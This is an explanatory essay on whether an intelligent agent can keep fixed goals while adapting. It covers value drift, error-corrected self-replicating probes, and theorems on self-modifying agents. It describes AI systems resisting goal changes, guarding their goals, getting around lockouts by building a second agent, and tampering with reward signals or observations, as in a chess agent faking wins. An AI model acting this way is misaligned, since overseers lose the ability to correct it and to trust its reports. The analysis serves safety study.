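# Can an intelligent system adapt to threats while keeping its goals fixed?

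## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Goal stability, in the theory of artificial intelligence and of agents generally, is the problem of whether an agent can keep pursuing the same ends while it changes how it acts in response to threats or changes in its surroundings. Evolution adapts living things by random variation and selection, and over enough generations it changes what an animal strives for as well as how it strives. Many writers on AI have held that an intelligent agent could avoid this change in goals, because it could deliberately redesign its methods and leave its goals alone.

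Suppose thieves steal the wire from a machine that makes paperclips. The machine changes its locks, drops the supplier whose driver tipped off the thieves, and starts keeping its wire in two places. It now works quite differently, but its goal is still to make paperclips. Having a goal in this sense need not involve feelings. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of whether advanced AI could hold values fixed for millions of years, defines a system as having a goal if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving that goal, and if its lapses are accidental mistakes.

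The paperclip maximizer is a standard example in this literature. The wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* traces it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, around 2003. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a vastly intelligent system that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible and resists every attempt to change that goal. The example is useful because the goal is so silly that nobody will mistake it for a sign of wisdom.

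Suppose a lineage of machines cannot plan. Each machine builds copies of itself from a blueprint but makes errors in the copying. One error thickens the bolt on a copy's workshop door. Thieves avoid that workshop, so the copy survives to build more machines with thick bolts, and after many generations the workshops are hard to rob. But errors can occur anywhere in the blueprint, including the part that makes the machines turn wire into paperclips. A copy that has lost this part can use all its wire to build more copies, and it may well outbreed the machines that still make paperclips. The lineage has adapted to the thieves, but a copying error could have changed its goal of making paperclips as easily as it changed the bolts.

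An unplanned change of this kind, made when a system is copied or modified, is a mutation. Selection is when variants that persist and multiply better become more common. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) points out that scarcity and competition are not enough for selection. Replicators must also differ in ways that affect how fast they reproduce, their offspring must inherit those differences faithfully, and the process must repeat for many rounds. The robbed machine in its workshop relied on none of this when it made a purposeful adaptation, which is a change of method that an agent chooses because it predicts the change will serve its present goals.

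The two processes can mix. Companies compete and go bankrupt, but Yudkowsky argued that people design most of what is complex about a company, and that bankruptcy filters the results only a little.

### Goals, methods and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an agent's values are all of its final goals. A method is anything the agent uses to pursue those goals, including beliefs, skills, plans, tools, code and subgoals. For example, keeping thieves away from its wire is a subgoal of the paperclip machine, which would drop it if wire became worthless to everyone else. Bostrom (2012) used the same distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* to argue that intelligent agents have a reason to protect their goals. The argument covers only final goals, because any competent agent will keep revising its subgoals as it learns.

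Some methods change the agent itself. In self-modification, an agent changes its own code, weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts), memory or instructions, or builds a replacement for itself. The successor is the modified agent or its replacement. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, singled out self-modification as especially delicate because one change to the code, whether a faster algorithm or a mistake, affects everything the agent does from then on. A deliberate upgrade can also introduce a mutation if the programmer, human or machine, makes an error.

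To reason about such choices, theorists usually give the agent a utility function: a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, which the agent tries to make as large as possible on average. The average is the expected utility. For each action, multiply the number attached to every outcome by that outcome's probability, then add up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

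Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes this year. With its old lock, it has an even chance of a robbery, which would leave it with 400 clips instead of 1,000, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 700. A new lock costs the equivalent of 50 clips and cuts the chance of a robbery to one in ten. This raises expected utility to 0.1 × 350 + 0.9 × 950 = 890, so the machine buys the lock. It could also switch to making staples, which local thieves don't steal. It would then make 1,000 staples with no risk of robbery, but this option has a utility of zero because the machine evaluates it with the utility function it has when choosing, which counts paperclips.

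Omohundro appealed to a theorem from economics to argue that real agents would behave this way. Under this theorem, an agent that does not act as if it maximized some expected utility can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel travelling in circles, and a rival can charge them for each leg. This argument is weaker in practice than it looks. Bostrom made the point about incoherent beliefs, which a bookmaker can turn into guaranteed losses. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by leaving those beliefs uncorrected. A utility function is best treated as an idealized model of an agent with definite goals, and a given AI system may or may not contain anything like one.

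### What counts as drift

From here on, value drift means a change in an agent's final goals that the agent would not have endorsed under its earlier goals. Other definitions are looser. Dakara, in an entry for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, uses the term for changes in values over time, often unintended ones, and includes cases where an AI comes to interpret its goals differently as it learns. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Experimenters can measure this, but an agent can also deviate because it lost track of its instructions or made a bad guess, and then the fault may lie in its methods rather than its goals.

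The clause about endorsement is there because an agent may welcome some changes to its goals in advance. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child. They may not care much for children now, but they predict that they will come to value this one for its own sake. They go ahead knowing that their final goals will change, perhaps because they already want to become people who care in that way, and it would be odd to call this drift. A comment under the post *Value drift threat models* also makes endorsement the test, and adds that an agent can drift without anyone rebuilding it. A rapid and permanent change of surroundings is enough, because the agent must then apply its values to situations they were never fitted to.

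A change of plan is easy to tell from goal drift in principle, but not always from behavior alone. If the paperclip machine stops making clips for six months to build a wire mill, an onlooker might think its goal had changed, when it has only switched to a slower plan meant to produce more clips.

A better understanding of the same goal is harder to classify. Suppose the machine has always made paperclips from steel wire, then learns that its makers would have called a plastic clip a paperclip too, and starts moulding plastic. Its goal may have changed, or it may have found out what its goal was. Bostrom distinguishes a change in an agent's beliefs about its final goals from a change in the goals themselves, and suggests that people often seem relaxed about their goals drifting because they do not know precisely what those goals are. The distinction is real but hard to apply. One reader of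 *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a post arguing that no AI can protect its goals from selection, admitted they were unsure how drifting values differ from the same principles applied to new knowledge.

*AGI and Lock-in* offers three grounds for suspecting drift in an agent that has learned a great deal. The first is that the agent contradicts original values that were stated so clearly that any sensible listener would see the conflict, as when a paperclip machine starts making staples. The second is that the earlier version of the agent, given a short, faithful summary of what the later version wants, would be confident that the later version had broken a rule it never wanted broken. For example, the later machine may have decided that pictures of paperclips count, which would appall the earlier one. The third is that the agent's conclusions depend on something the agent itself considers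 irrelevant, such as whether it reads the plastics catalogue before the steel catalogue. The machine might accept plastic clips if it reads the plastics catalogue first and reject them if it reads the steel catalogue first.

These are grounds for suspicion, not a definition. The last one applies as readily to a goal that was vague from the start as to one that changed. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that the line between reasonable learning and drift depends on the goal. A goal like "make paperclips" leaves much less to interpret than "preserve democracy".

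### The claim and its five conditions

The strongest form of the claim is that no threat ever forces a sufficiently intelligent agent to change its final goals. If different goals would have produced some useful behaviour, the agent can adopt that behaviour as a means to the goals it already has. On this view, it can keep its final goals indefinitely while everything else about it changes.

In the post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas argues that competition would in time strip AI systems of every goal except existing. A commenter replied that a paperclip maximizer's values don't need to drift, because it will already prefer whichever action it expects to lead to more paperclips. That action can be "try to survive", or even "behave exactly as an agent with drifting values would". In 2003, Bostrom explained why such an agent would not give up its goal on purpose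 by comparing it to a friend, since someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you was never much of a friend. He limited the argument to agents with a definite, explicit top goal, which human beings, with their shifting mix of drives and ideals, may not have.

Critics mostly grant that a clever agent can change its methods deliberately, but they doubt that only its deliberate changes matter. Another commenter on Berglas's post replied that if survival demands constant adaptation, a precise and fixed set of values may be incompatible with it. The same disagreement appears in the replies to *Deconfusing AI and evolution*. One reader expected a superintelligence under threat to change itself explicitly and intentionally, leaving its priorities untouched. The post's author answered that a "single" AI is a changing population of hardware parts and pieces of code, and that some variants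 will spread through it whatever its central controller intends.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* separates the logical possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximizer from the empirical question of whether such a goal would last through realistic training, selection, self-modification and competition. Hardly anything follows from the logical possibility. The claim that an intelligent system can adapt to threats while keeping its goals fixed is empirical, or at least has to be if anyone is going to rely on it.

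People might rely on stable goals or fear them, depending on the goal. If the claim is true, an AI that starts out friendly will not rid itself of its friendliness. An AI that ends up wanting paperclips because its well-meaning programmers made a mistake will also keep wanting them, even as it turns the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom drew both conclusions in the same paper. *AGI and Lock-in* finds a similar risk and benefit in the stability of whole societies. Institutions that hold on to badly chosen values could be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's entire future, yet liberal democracy and basic rights may need some stability to survive in the long run. The paper suggests that the best arrangement might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. If goals drift whatever anyone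 does, the starting goals may do less lasting harm or good, and nothing ensures that the drift leads anywhere better.

The claim bundles together several things that could fail separately. For an agent to keep its final goals while its methods change, five conditions have to hold:

1. The goal can be copied without error, within the agent and from the agent to its successors.
2. The agent wants to keep the goal.
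3. The agent can check that a changed version of itself still has it.
4. Learning does not alter it.
5. Rivals free of the constraint do not displace the agent.

*AGI and Lock-in* explains that error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and executes programs correctly, but a program that runs exactly as written may still change unpredictably as it takes in new data. Whether an agent's goals stay fixed as it learns therefore depends largely on separability, which here means that the goals are stored apart from what the agent learns, so that learning leaves them unchanged. Human values seem to lack separability, since they appear to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought.

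Omohundro gave the classic argument for why an agent would want to keep its goals, but wanting to keep them doesn't give an agent the ability to check that its successor will share them. An agent that sincerely wants to make paperclips could still make a subtle mistake in the machine that replaces it. An agent also won't always want to keep its goals. Bostrom lists situations in which it would have reason to change its own final goals, for instance to make a promise that others can trust, or to free the storage used by a part of its utility function that it will almost never need.

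An agent could satisfy the other four conditions for a thousand years, with its goal fixed throughout, and still fail the rivalry condition by losing its wire, workshop and hardware to a competitor that used no resources on paperclips. An agent with no competitors meets this condition automatically. This is one reason why people who argue about a single dominant AI and people who argue about many competing ones so often fail to address each other's points.

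Self-replicating machines with error-checked blueprints test whether a system can copy its goal accurately. An agent able to rewrite its own utility function tests whether it would want to keep its goal, and a machine that must prove things about its successor tests whether a system can check that its goal has been kept. Agents whose concepts change, language models trained on new tasks, and AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and code all test the effect of learning. An institution of AI systems checked against a stored original tests checking and learning together. A population of rival AI systems tests whether a fixed goal can survive competition.

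## Self-replicating machines with error-checked blueprints

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that ours is the only technological civilization in the galaxy, because machines from any other would already have reached the solar system, where nobody has found any. An older civilization could build a probe that flies to a nearby star, mines an asteroid, makes copies of itself and sends them on to more stars. Ellery calculated in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) that if each probe builds two more in every generation, 24 generations produce about 424 billion probes, which could fill the galaxy in around a million years.

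Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no cautious civilization would build self-replicating probes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, describes their worry that a mutation might lead a probe to wipe out its makers' home world, or to escape every limit on its reproduction and turn the galaxy's matter into more probes. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit Michael Arbib with the first scientific proposal for such probes, in 1974, and Arbib was already asking, "What if they start to mutate?"

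Tipler acknowledged the danger in the original paper, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. Alex Ellery, a space engineer, makes this answer more specific in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (2024). He argues that error-correcting codes, which already protect spacecraft memory from radiation, can prevent mutation "to any arbitrary degree". The wider dispute over self-replication continued this July with *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026).

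Each probe carries a mission in its blueprint, such as exploring and reporting home, and copies it with the rest. In the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, one part builds, another copies the blueprint, and a controller runs them both. An extra module can handle anything else the machine does. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains that damage to the core parts leaves a machine unable to reproduce, while a change to the extra module passes to its descendants. A probe's mission would sit in that module, which makes it the part most at risk, because a probe could lose its mission and keep reproducing, like the miscopied paperclip machines.

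### How a code repairs a blueprint

A computer stores a blueprint as bits, each a 0 or a 1. Suppose each bit has a 0.01 chance of flipping to the opposite value while the machine stores or copies it. The simplest protection is a repetition code: keep three copies and, for each bit, go with the majority. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip. There are three ways for exactly two to flip and one way for all three to, so the chance is

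3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three must flip, which happens about once in 100,000 times. Every further pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of around 30.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong | Wrong bits to expect in a million-bit blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
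| 7 | 1 in 3 million | 0.3 |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 0.01 |

The machine also has to correct errors as it goes. Suppose a lineage passes down three copies of a bit through 24 generations, and each copy has the same 0.01 chance of flipping each time. If only the last generation takes a majority vote, the result is wrong about 10% of the time. If every generation votes and rewrites all three copies to match the majority, the final bit is wrong only about 0.7% of the time.

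Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, suggest five copies of each "gene" for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, matching the five computers aboard the Space Shuttle. They note that *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium famous for surviving radiation, carries four to ten copies of its genome.

To repair any single error in four bits of data by repetition, the machine would have to store twelve bits. A Hamming code needs only seven, the four data bits and three extra bits. Each extra bit records whether a particular three of the data bits add up to an odd or an even number, which gives the machine three checks to run. Each of the seven bits, if it flips, makes a different combination of checks fail, so the machine can work out which bit flipped and flip it back.

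A string of bits that passes all the checks is a codeword, and the distance between two codewords is the number of places where they differ. The machine repairs a damaged string by replacing it with the nearest codeword. If any two codewords differ in at least *d* places, this method corrects any *e* errors as long as 2*e* + 1 ≤ *d*, because the damaged string is still closer to the original codeword than to any other. For the Hamming code, *d* is 3, so it can correct one error.

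Reed-Solomon codes apply the same idea to groups of bits, called symbols. A block of *n* symbols that carries *k* symbols of data has a distance of *n* − *k* + 1, the largest possible. The version in the spacecraft standard that Ellery and Eiben describe encodes 223 symbols of data as 255, which takes 14% more storage. Its distance is 33, so it can correct up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the block. If each symbol independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, only about one block in 700 million has more errors than the code can correct.

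Engineers can also nest one code inside another and protect some instructions more than others. Ellery suggests deeper coding for critical instructions, such as the number of offspring. A designer could do the same for a probe's mission and give less important parts less protection. Something similar may happen in nature. Ellery and Eiben point to the genes that lay out an animal's body from head to tail, which have diverged little in 540 million years.

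Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem sets the limit on such savings. For a given level of noise, any redundancy above a fixed amount can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes, provided the blocks are long enough. If bits flip 1% of the time, that amount is only about 9% extra storage. Long blocks help because the share of flipped bits in them is almost always very close to 1%, so the designer knows how much damage to plan for. The theorem doesn't explain how to build these codes, but according to *AGI and Lock-in*, the best modern ones come close to the limit.

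A machine must also act on its blueprint, and it can make errors as it computes. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a remedy that goes back to von Neumann's work in 1952. The machine breaks the computation into steps, runs each step on several pieces of hardware, and passes the most common result to the next step. Each added piece of hardware cuts the error rate by a roughly constant factor, so the number of pieces needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations. A computation of *w* operations then takes about *w* log *w* operations in total. Going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles the number of times the machine must run each step.

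### A tiny chance is not zero

An error-correcting code can make mutation in a self-replicating machine very unlikely, but not impossible. In one online exchange about replicators, a participant described a code that stores *N* bits of data in a string of *M* bits and can rebuild the data from any *N* intact bits. If *M* is twice *N*, the participant reasoned, more than half the string must go bad before the machine loses any data. The other participant agreed that the chance of mutation becomes "absolutely zero" and found this terrifying, because the descendants of a badly designed superintelligence could then never evolve into something better.

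Mutations are harder to repair than losses because they usually change symbols silently. If a machine knows which symbols are missing, a code with distance *d* can restore up to *d* − 1 of them. It can correct only about half as many symbols that are wrong but look normal, because the machine also has to find them. A Reed-Solomon code that doubles the length of a blueprint can survive the loss of half the encoded symbols, but it guarantees a repair only if no more than a quarter are silently wrong. With more errors, the nearest codeword may belong to a different blueprint, which the machine would then restore without detecting an error.

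Random errors will occasionally exceed any fixed limit, so the chance of mutation never reaches zero. How small it needs to be depends on how many copies the machines will make. Ellery and Eiben call an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit desirable. If a probe's blueprint has a billion bits, each new copy then has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error. Ellery stresses that the blueprint only has to survive 24 generations, and along any single line of descent the risk is 24 in a million. But the whole fleet has 424 billion probes, so over 400,000 of them would be built with a new mutation.

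A little more redundancy solves this. If the designers cut the error rate by another factor of a million, they should expect less than one new mutant in the entire fleet. Ellery and Eiben also propose capping the number of generations with a Hayflick limit, named after the limit on how many times human cells can divide. They concede that, on one reading, codes like theirs only slow evolution rather than halt it.

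Some critics of Tipler made the opposite mistake of assuming that probes would need an infallible system. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' letters in Physics Today in 1982, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj predicted that the rule stopping probes from eating each other would eventually break down, because an infallible system would need infinite energy. Probes only need a low enough error rate, and Shannon's theorem shows that a finite amount of redundancy can achieve any error rate above zero.

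All these figures assume that errors occur independently. A meteor that hits a computer can destroy every copy inside it at once, and no error-correcting code can recover them. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are damaged or destroyed. Even that doesn't protect against a fault that all the copies share, such as a bug in the program that counts the votes.

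### Faults that the blueprint does not contain

Error-checking codes help less with building a probe's copies out of metal than with copying its blueprint. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that machines cut, weld and weigh with limited precision. Even "without a single bit being changed", a slightly inaccurate machine can build slightly worse machines, which build worse ones still.

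Kowald illustrates the problem with a toy model. A probe's working condition *S* falls by a fixed fraction in each generation, and the time *T* that it needs to replicate grows as *S* approaches a level *S*_d at which replication stops:

S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here *n* is the number of generations, *q* is the share of function that survives each copying, and *k* sets the overall speed. If each copying loses 5% of function (*q* = 0.95) and the breakdown level is 10% (*S*_d = 0.1), the lineage fails after 45 generations. If neighbouring stars are five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. They take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100.

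In 2022, Ellery answered that error-correcting codes can make replication as accurate as necessary. This misses Kowald's point, since the errors are not in the data. Ellery's better answer, in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), is that precise measurement and calibration can maintain the quality of the parts. For example, a machine that copies its parent's ruler can avoid inheriting the ruler's errors by checking the copy against the wavelength of a known kind of light.

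Kowald's formula assumes that nothing restores lost precision. Suppose that calibration removes half of the inaccuracy a machine would otherwise pass on, while each round of building adds 1%. The inaccuracy then settles at 2%, because half of 2% plus 1% is 2%. Something similar happens in living cells. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including those for new ribosomes, and they make mistakes. Above a certain threshold of accuracy, their error rate levels off instead of continuing to rise.

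Kowald accepts that a stable probe is possible, but argues that nobody would pay for one. Builders with finite lifespans want quick results from nearby stars, and strict quality control slows replication. This might explain why we see no probes, but it hardly applies to a builder who cares above all about keeping a goal intact. Kowald's probes also fail by wearing out, and a worn-out probe can no longer carry out its mission but hasn't acquired a different mission.

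Some physical faults could pass from parent to offspring as well as degrade a lineage. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix, who warned that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold in the same way without any change to DNA. A defective lever might reliably cause the same defect in every lever it helps make. Because the fault would be outside the blueprint, no error-checking code would catch it.

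A faulty mechanical part, such as a bad lever, is unlikely to change a goal held in digital memory. An inherited fault is more dangerous in the hardware that reads the memory. If a machine's reader misreads the mission, and the machine builds new readers that misread it in the same way, every descendant will pursue a different goal even though its copy of the blueprint is perfect.

The danger grows if a machine's behaviour depends on analogue circuits, whose values vary continuously. Ellery and Eiben's lunar factory would keep its program in digital memory but print its controllers as analogue neural networks. Printed circuits vary, so each network would need some adjustment after manufacture. Ellery and Eiben call this a quandary because they also want to forbid the machines to learn.

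Software largely avoids these problems. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that almost all current AI systems run on discrete numbers. A computer can copy a file of numbers without having to build any physical parts.

### Designs that cannot evolve

Freitas and Merkle want replicators that don't pass on mutations. One of their tools is a checksum, a short number that the machine calculates from its whole blueprint. Before it builds a copy, the machine recalculates the number and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, it stops construction or even destroys itself. A 64-bit checksum would miss a random error about once in 18 billion billion times. Because the check covers the entire blueprint, an error in a probe's mission prevents it from reproducing, just as an error in its building instructions would.

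They also favour brittle designs, in which a small random change nearly always breaks the machine. Yudkowsky's explanation is that living things evolved through many small changes, each of which left a working organism, so further small changes often work too. Human engineers take large leaps between designs, and a random error in one is unlikely to produce another that works. If the machine can replicate without its mission, brittleness alone would not protect the mission, which is why the checksum matters.

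Von Neumann wanted his machines to be able to evolve greater complexity, so he recommended storing the steps for building a machine, like a recipe. A small change to an early step can then transform the result. Freitas and Merkle reverse this advice. A safer replicator would store a plan of the finished parts. It could also drop von Neumann's requirement that it be able to build anything. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler went further and concluded that building a mechanical replicator capable of evolving would be a separate and difficult project.

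This stability limits adaptation. Ellery (2022) argues that an interstellar probe must adapt to unfamiliar star systems, which implies that it can learn or evolve. But Ellery also proposes storing the probe's control system in read-only form so that it cannot learn. Engineers could still transmit new designs from home, but they would then be doing much of the adapting. A paperclip machine built this way could not invent a better lock after a robbery and would have to wait for someone to send one.

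If its makers let the machine learn, they could still lock its goal in read-only memory, but this would be enough only if the goal were self-contained. "Make paperclips" depends on the machine's rule for recognizing paperclips, and that rule may be in the part that learns. Suppose the machine's program, running exactly as written, gradually revises the rule until it accepts staples. The machine then encodes the new rule and saves five copies. The result is a valid codeword, so the code will protect the new rule from radiation as reliably as it protected the original.

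## An agent able to rewrite its own utility function

An error-correcting code can't stop a machine from deliberately overwriting its goal. An agent with full access to its code could replace its goal at any time, so the goal will last only if the agent wants to keep it.

### Why an agent would refuse a new goal

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost every AI system would want to protect its utility function. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro described an agent that loves books and meets a malicious arsonist, who suggests modifying it to want to burn them. Like the paperclip machine that turned down staples, the agent judges the suggestion by its present utility function. It refuses because its successor would burn books for years, even though the successor would be content.

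*Preference Stability* describes Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and he expects that he would kill people if he took the pill, so he refuses. A paperclip maximizer would refuse to stop wanting paperclips for the same reason.

Omohundro thought this wish to keep a goal would shape the rest of the agent. Its builders may have buried the goal in complicated code. If the agent foresees that its successors will also modify themselves, it has a reason to write the goal down clearly, so that every later change serves it. On this view, the goal should survive even if the code changes completely. Designers might try to forbid self-modification by locking the agent out of its own code, or by giving it a kind of revulsion at changing it. Omohundro expected a capable agent to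 get around both, for instance by building a second agent to run the forbidden program.

Bostrom's later version, the instrumental convergence thesis, extends the argument to other subgoals. Staying alive, gaining resources and keeping its final goals unchanged would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue these subgoals. If this is right, people who don't know a superintelligence's goals can still predict that it will guard them.

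Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. An agent might want its stored utility function to be zero for as long as possible, and would then have to overwrite it. He also allowed the deletions to save storage that Bostrom lists.

Another exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, concerns threats. Suppose that hunting down a thief would leave the paperclip machine with 100 fewer clips and recover none of the stolen wire. A thief who knows this can rob the machine without fear. But if the machine rewrites its utility function so that it values revenge for its own sake, and shows the thief the new code, the thief will stay away. The machine then makes more paperclips than it would have with its old goal. It has adapted to a threat by changing its final goals, though this isn't value drift, because it made the change to further its earlier goal.

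### Three ways to value a rewrite

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and looked for where it fails. At each time step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses what it will be at the next step. It can choose a new utility function or a new policy, which is a rule that selects an action for every possible history. Choosing the one it already has counts as no modification. The model assumes the agent can make any modification at any time.

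The agent's utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less: utility one step away counts γ times as much as utility now, utility two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. An agent that received the maximum at every step would have a total of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is therefore the highest value any plan can have.

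The agent values a plan by adding up the discounted utilities it expects. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to do this. In the formulas below, *t* is the current step, *h*ₖ is everything that has happened in the world by step *k*, *u*ₜ is the current utility function, and E is an average over what the agent thinks might happen. Each sum runs from *k* = *t* onwards.

Hedonistic: V = E[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k) ]

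Ignorant: V = E[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ], if the present policy chooses all future actions

Realistic: V = E[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ], if each successor chooses its own actions

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function throughout but overlooks how a modification would change its later behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and predicts what its successors will do.

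Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command instead of a move changes the agent's utility function to one that always returns 1, whatever happens on the board.

Suppose that each step is one game, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the agent wins half its games, and γ is 0.9. If it leaves its utility function alone, it can expect 0.5 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A successor with the utility function "always 1" would have no reason to play well, so suppose it wins only 5% of its games. Counting from the first game after the change, the three agents would value the command like this:

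| Agent | Value of rewriting | Value of leaving the goal alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 5 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 5 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent expects to score 1 in every game, which gives the maximum of 10. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep winning half its games after the change. The realistic agent foresees that it will start losing, and it judges those losses by its current utility function. Gandhi reasons like the realistic agent when he refuses the pill.

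The hedonistic agent may be the most dangerous of the three. Once it has perfect utility, the only remaining threat is someone changing the function back. Everitt and colleagues warn that its only goal could become survival, which might make it very hard to stop. The ignorant agent is more likely to damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer. Designers can easily build an ignorant agent if they assume its actions affect only the outside world.

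### What the theorems prove

A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have then. Theorem 14 shows that such an agent can do no better than to rewrite its utility function to "always 1", because this plan has a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest any plan can have. The result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its successors will behave, because their behaviour no longer affects the score.

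Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications. The agent predicts all its later actions from its present policy, so if two plans differ only in which successor it installs today, it expects the same future under both and values them equally. It may therefore install a successor that performs terribly.

Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by that function. Suppose the agent's current policy is still choosing optimally but is about to install a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent could take the same action and install the original policy instead, which would do better if that observation came and no worse otherwise. Because the agent gives every observation some chance of happening,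 installing the original policy has a strictly higher expected value, so an optimal agent would not have picked the bad successor. The next policy must therefore also choose optimally, and the same argument applies to each policy after it.

The theorem's guarantee applies more directly to the agent's behaviour than to its utility function. A realistic agent might switch to a function that counts each win as 0.5 instead of 1, because its successor would make the same moves. A successor may also have foolish plans for situations that the agent's choices prevent it from ever reaching.

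In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to. Everitt and colleagues point out that this proof guarantees only that one of the best policies leaves the agent unmodified. That is true even of an ignorant agent, which might choose an equally rated policy that does modify it. Their Theorem 16 rules out harmful modifications however the agent chooses between equally rated policies, so it is a much more useful guarantee.

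The theorem applies only if neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on the modifications themselves. This excludes Omohundro's exceptions. A thief who reads the machine's new code and stays away is responding to a modification, and a utility function that refers to itself depends on one. The model doesn't limit storage, so the agent also has no reason to delete part of its goal to save space. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether an agent facing threats would ever change its goal to deter them.

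The model still allows adaptation by other means. A policy selects an action for every history, so it can include a rule such as "if thieves take the wire, change the locks" from the start. Everitt and colleagues note that even standard learning algorithms follow a single policy in this sense, although they respond differently to the same situation as they gain experience.

An agent whose policy is already optimal gains nothing from modifying itself. Real agents have room to improve, and the realistic calculation allows for that. If a better search method would let the chess agent win 60% of its games, the agent compares 6 with 5 and installs the method. But the agent has to know what the new code will do. Everitt and colleagues assume that it knows, whereas the Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite will help before making it.

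### Cheating without changing the goal

A realistic agent can keep its utility function and still fail to do what its designers intended. The chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, which its designers meant as a sign that it had won. Suppose it finds a way to make the chess program report every game as a win. Its unchanged utility function assigns 10 to tampering and 5 to honest play, so it tampers. Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out, because the agent has changed the evidence of winning without changing its goal.

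Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied this problem in 2011 with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. Hibbard sets out their argument for an agent that seeks rewards. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and let *r* be the average reward it can earn honestly if the box exists. The value of trying the box is at least *P*, since a working box supplies a reward of 1 every time. The value of honest play is at most

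r × P + (1 − P)

which generously assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. With *r* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.5, the bounds are 0.5 for the box and 0.75 for honest play, so the agent might still play honestly. At *P* = 0.9 they are 0.9 and 0.55, and the agent will use the box. As it explores, it can become more and more certain that the box works.

Orseau and Ring argued that agents that seek a particular observation or try to predict their observations would also use the box, but that an agent that seeks knowledge would not do so consistently. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

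Omohundro's chess robot has a similar incentive. If its utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins, it can increase the number without winning. Omohundro's answer was to define utility by what should happen in the world. Hibbard proposed a way to do this for an agent that has to learn what the world is like. The agent builds a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model. Hibbard's example is a pair of dogs resting out of sight in the kitchen. An owner who cares about the dogs wants them to be well, and a false picture of happy dogs doesn't satisfy that.

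Hibbard uses two worked examples, rather than a general proof, to show that such agents can avoid the delusion box. The designers must also describe the goal in terms that will match something in the model the agent eventually learns. If they write "dogs" and nothing in the model fits that description, the agent fails or keeps searching for a match.

### Small mistakes that grow

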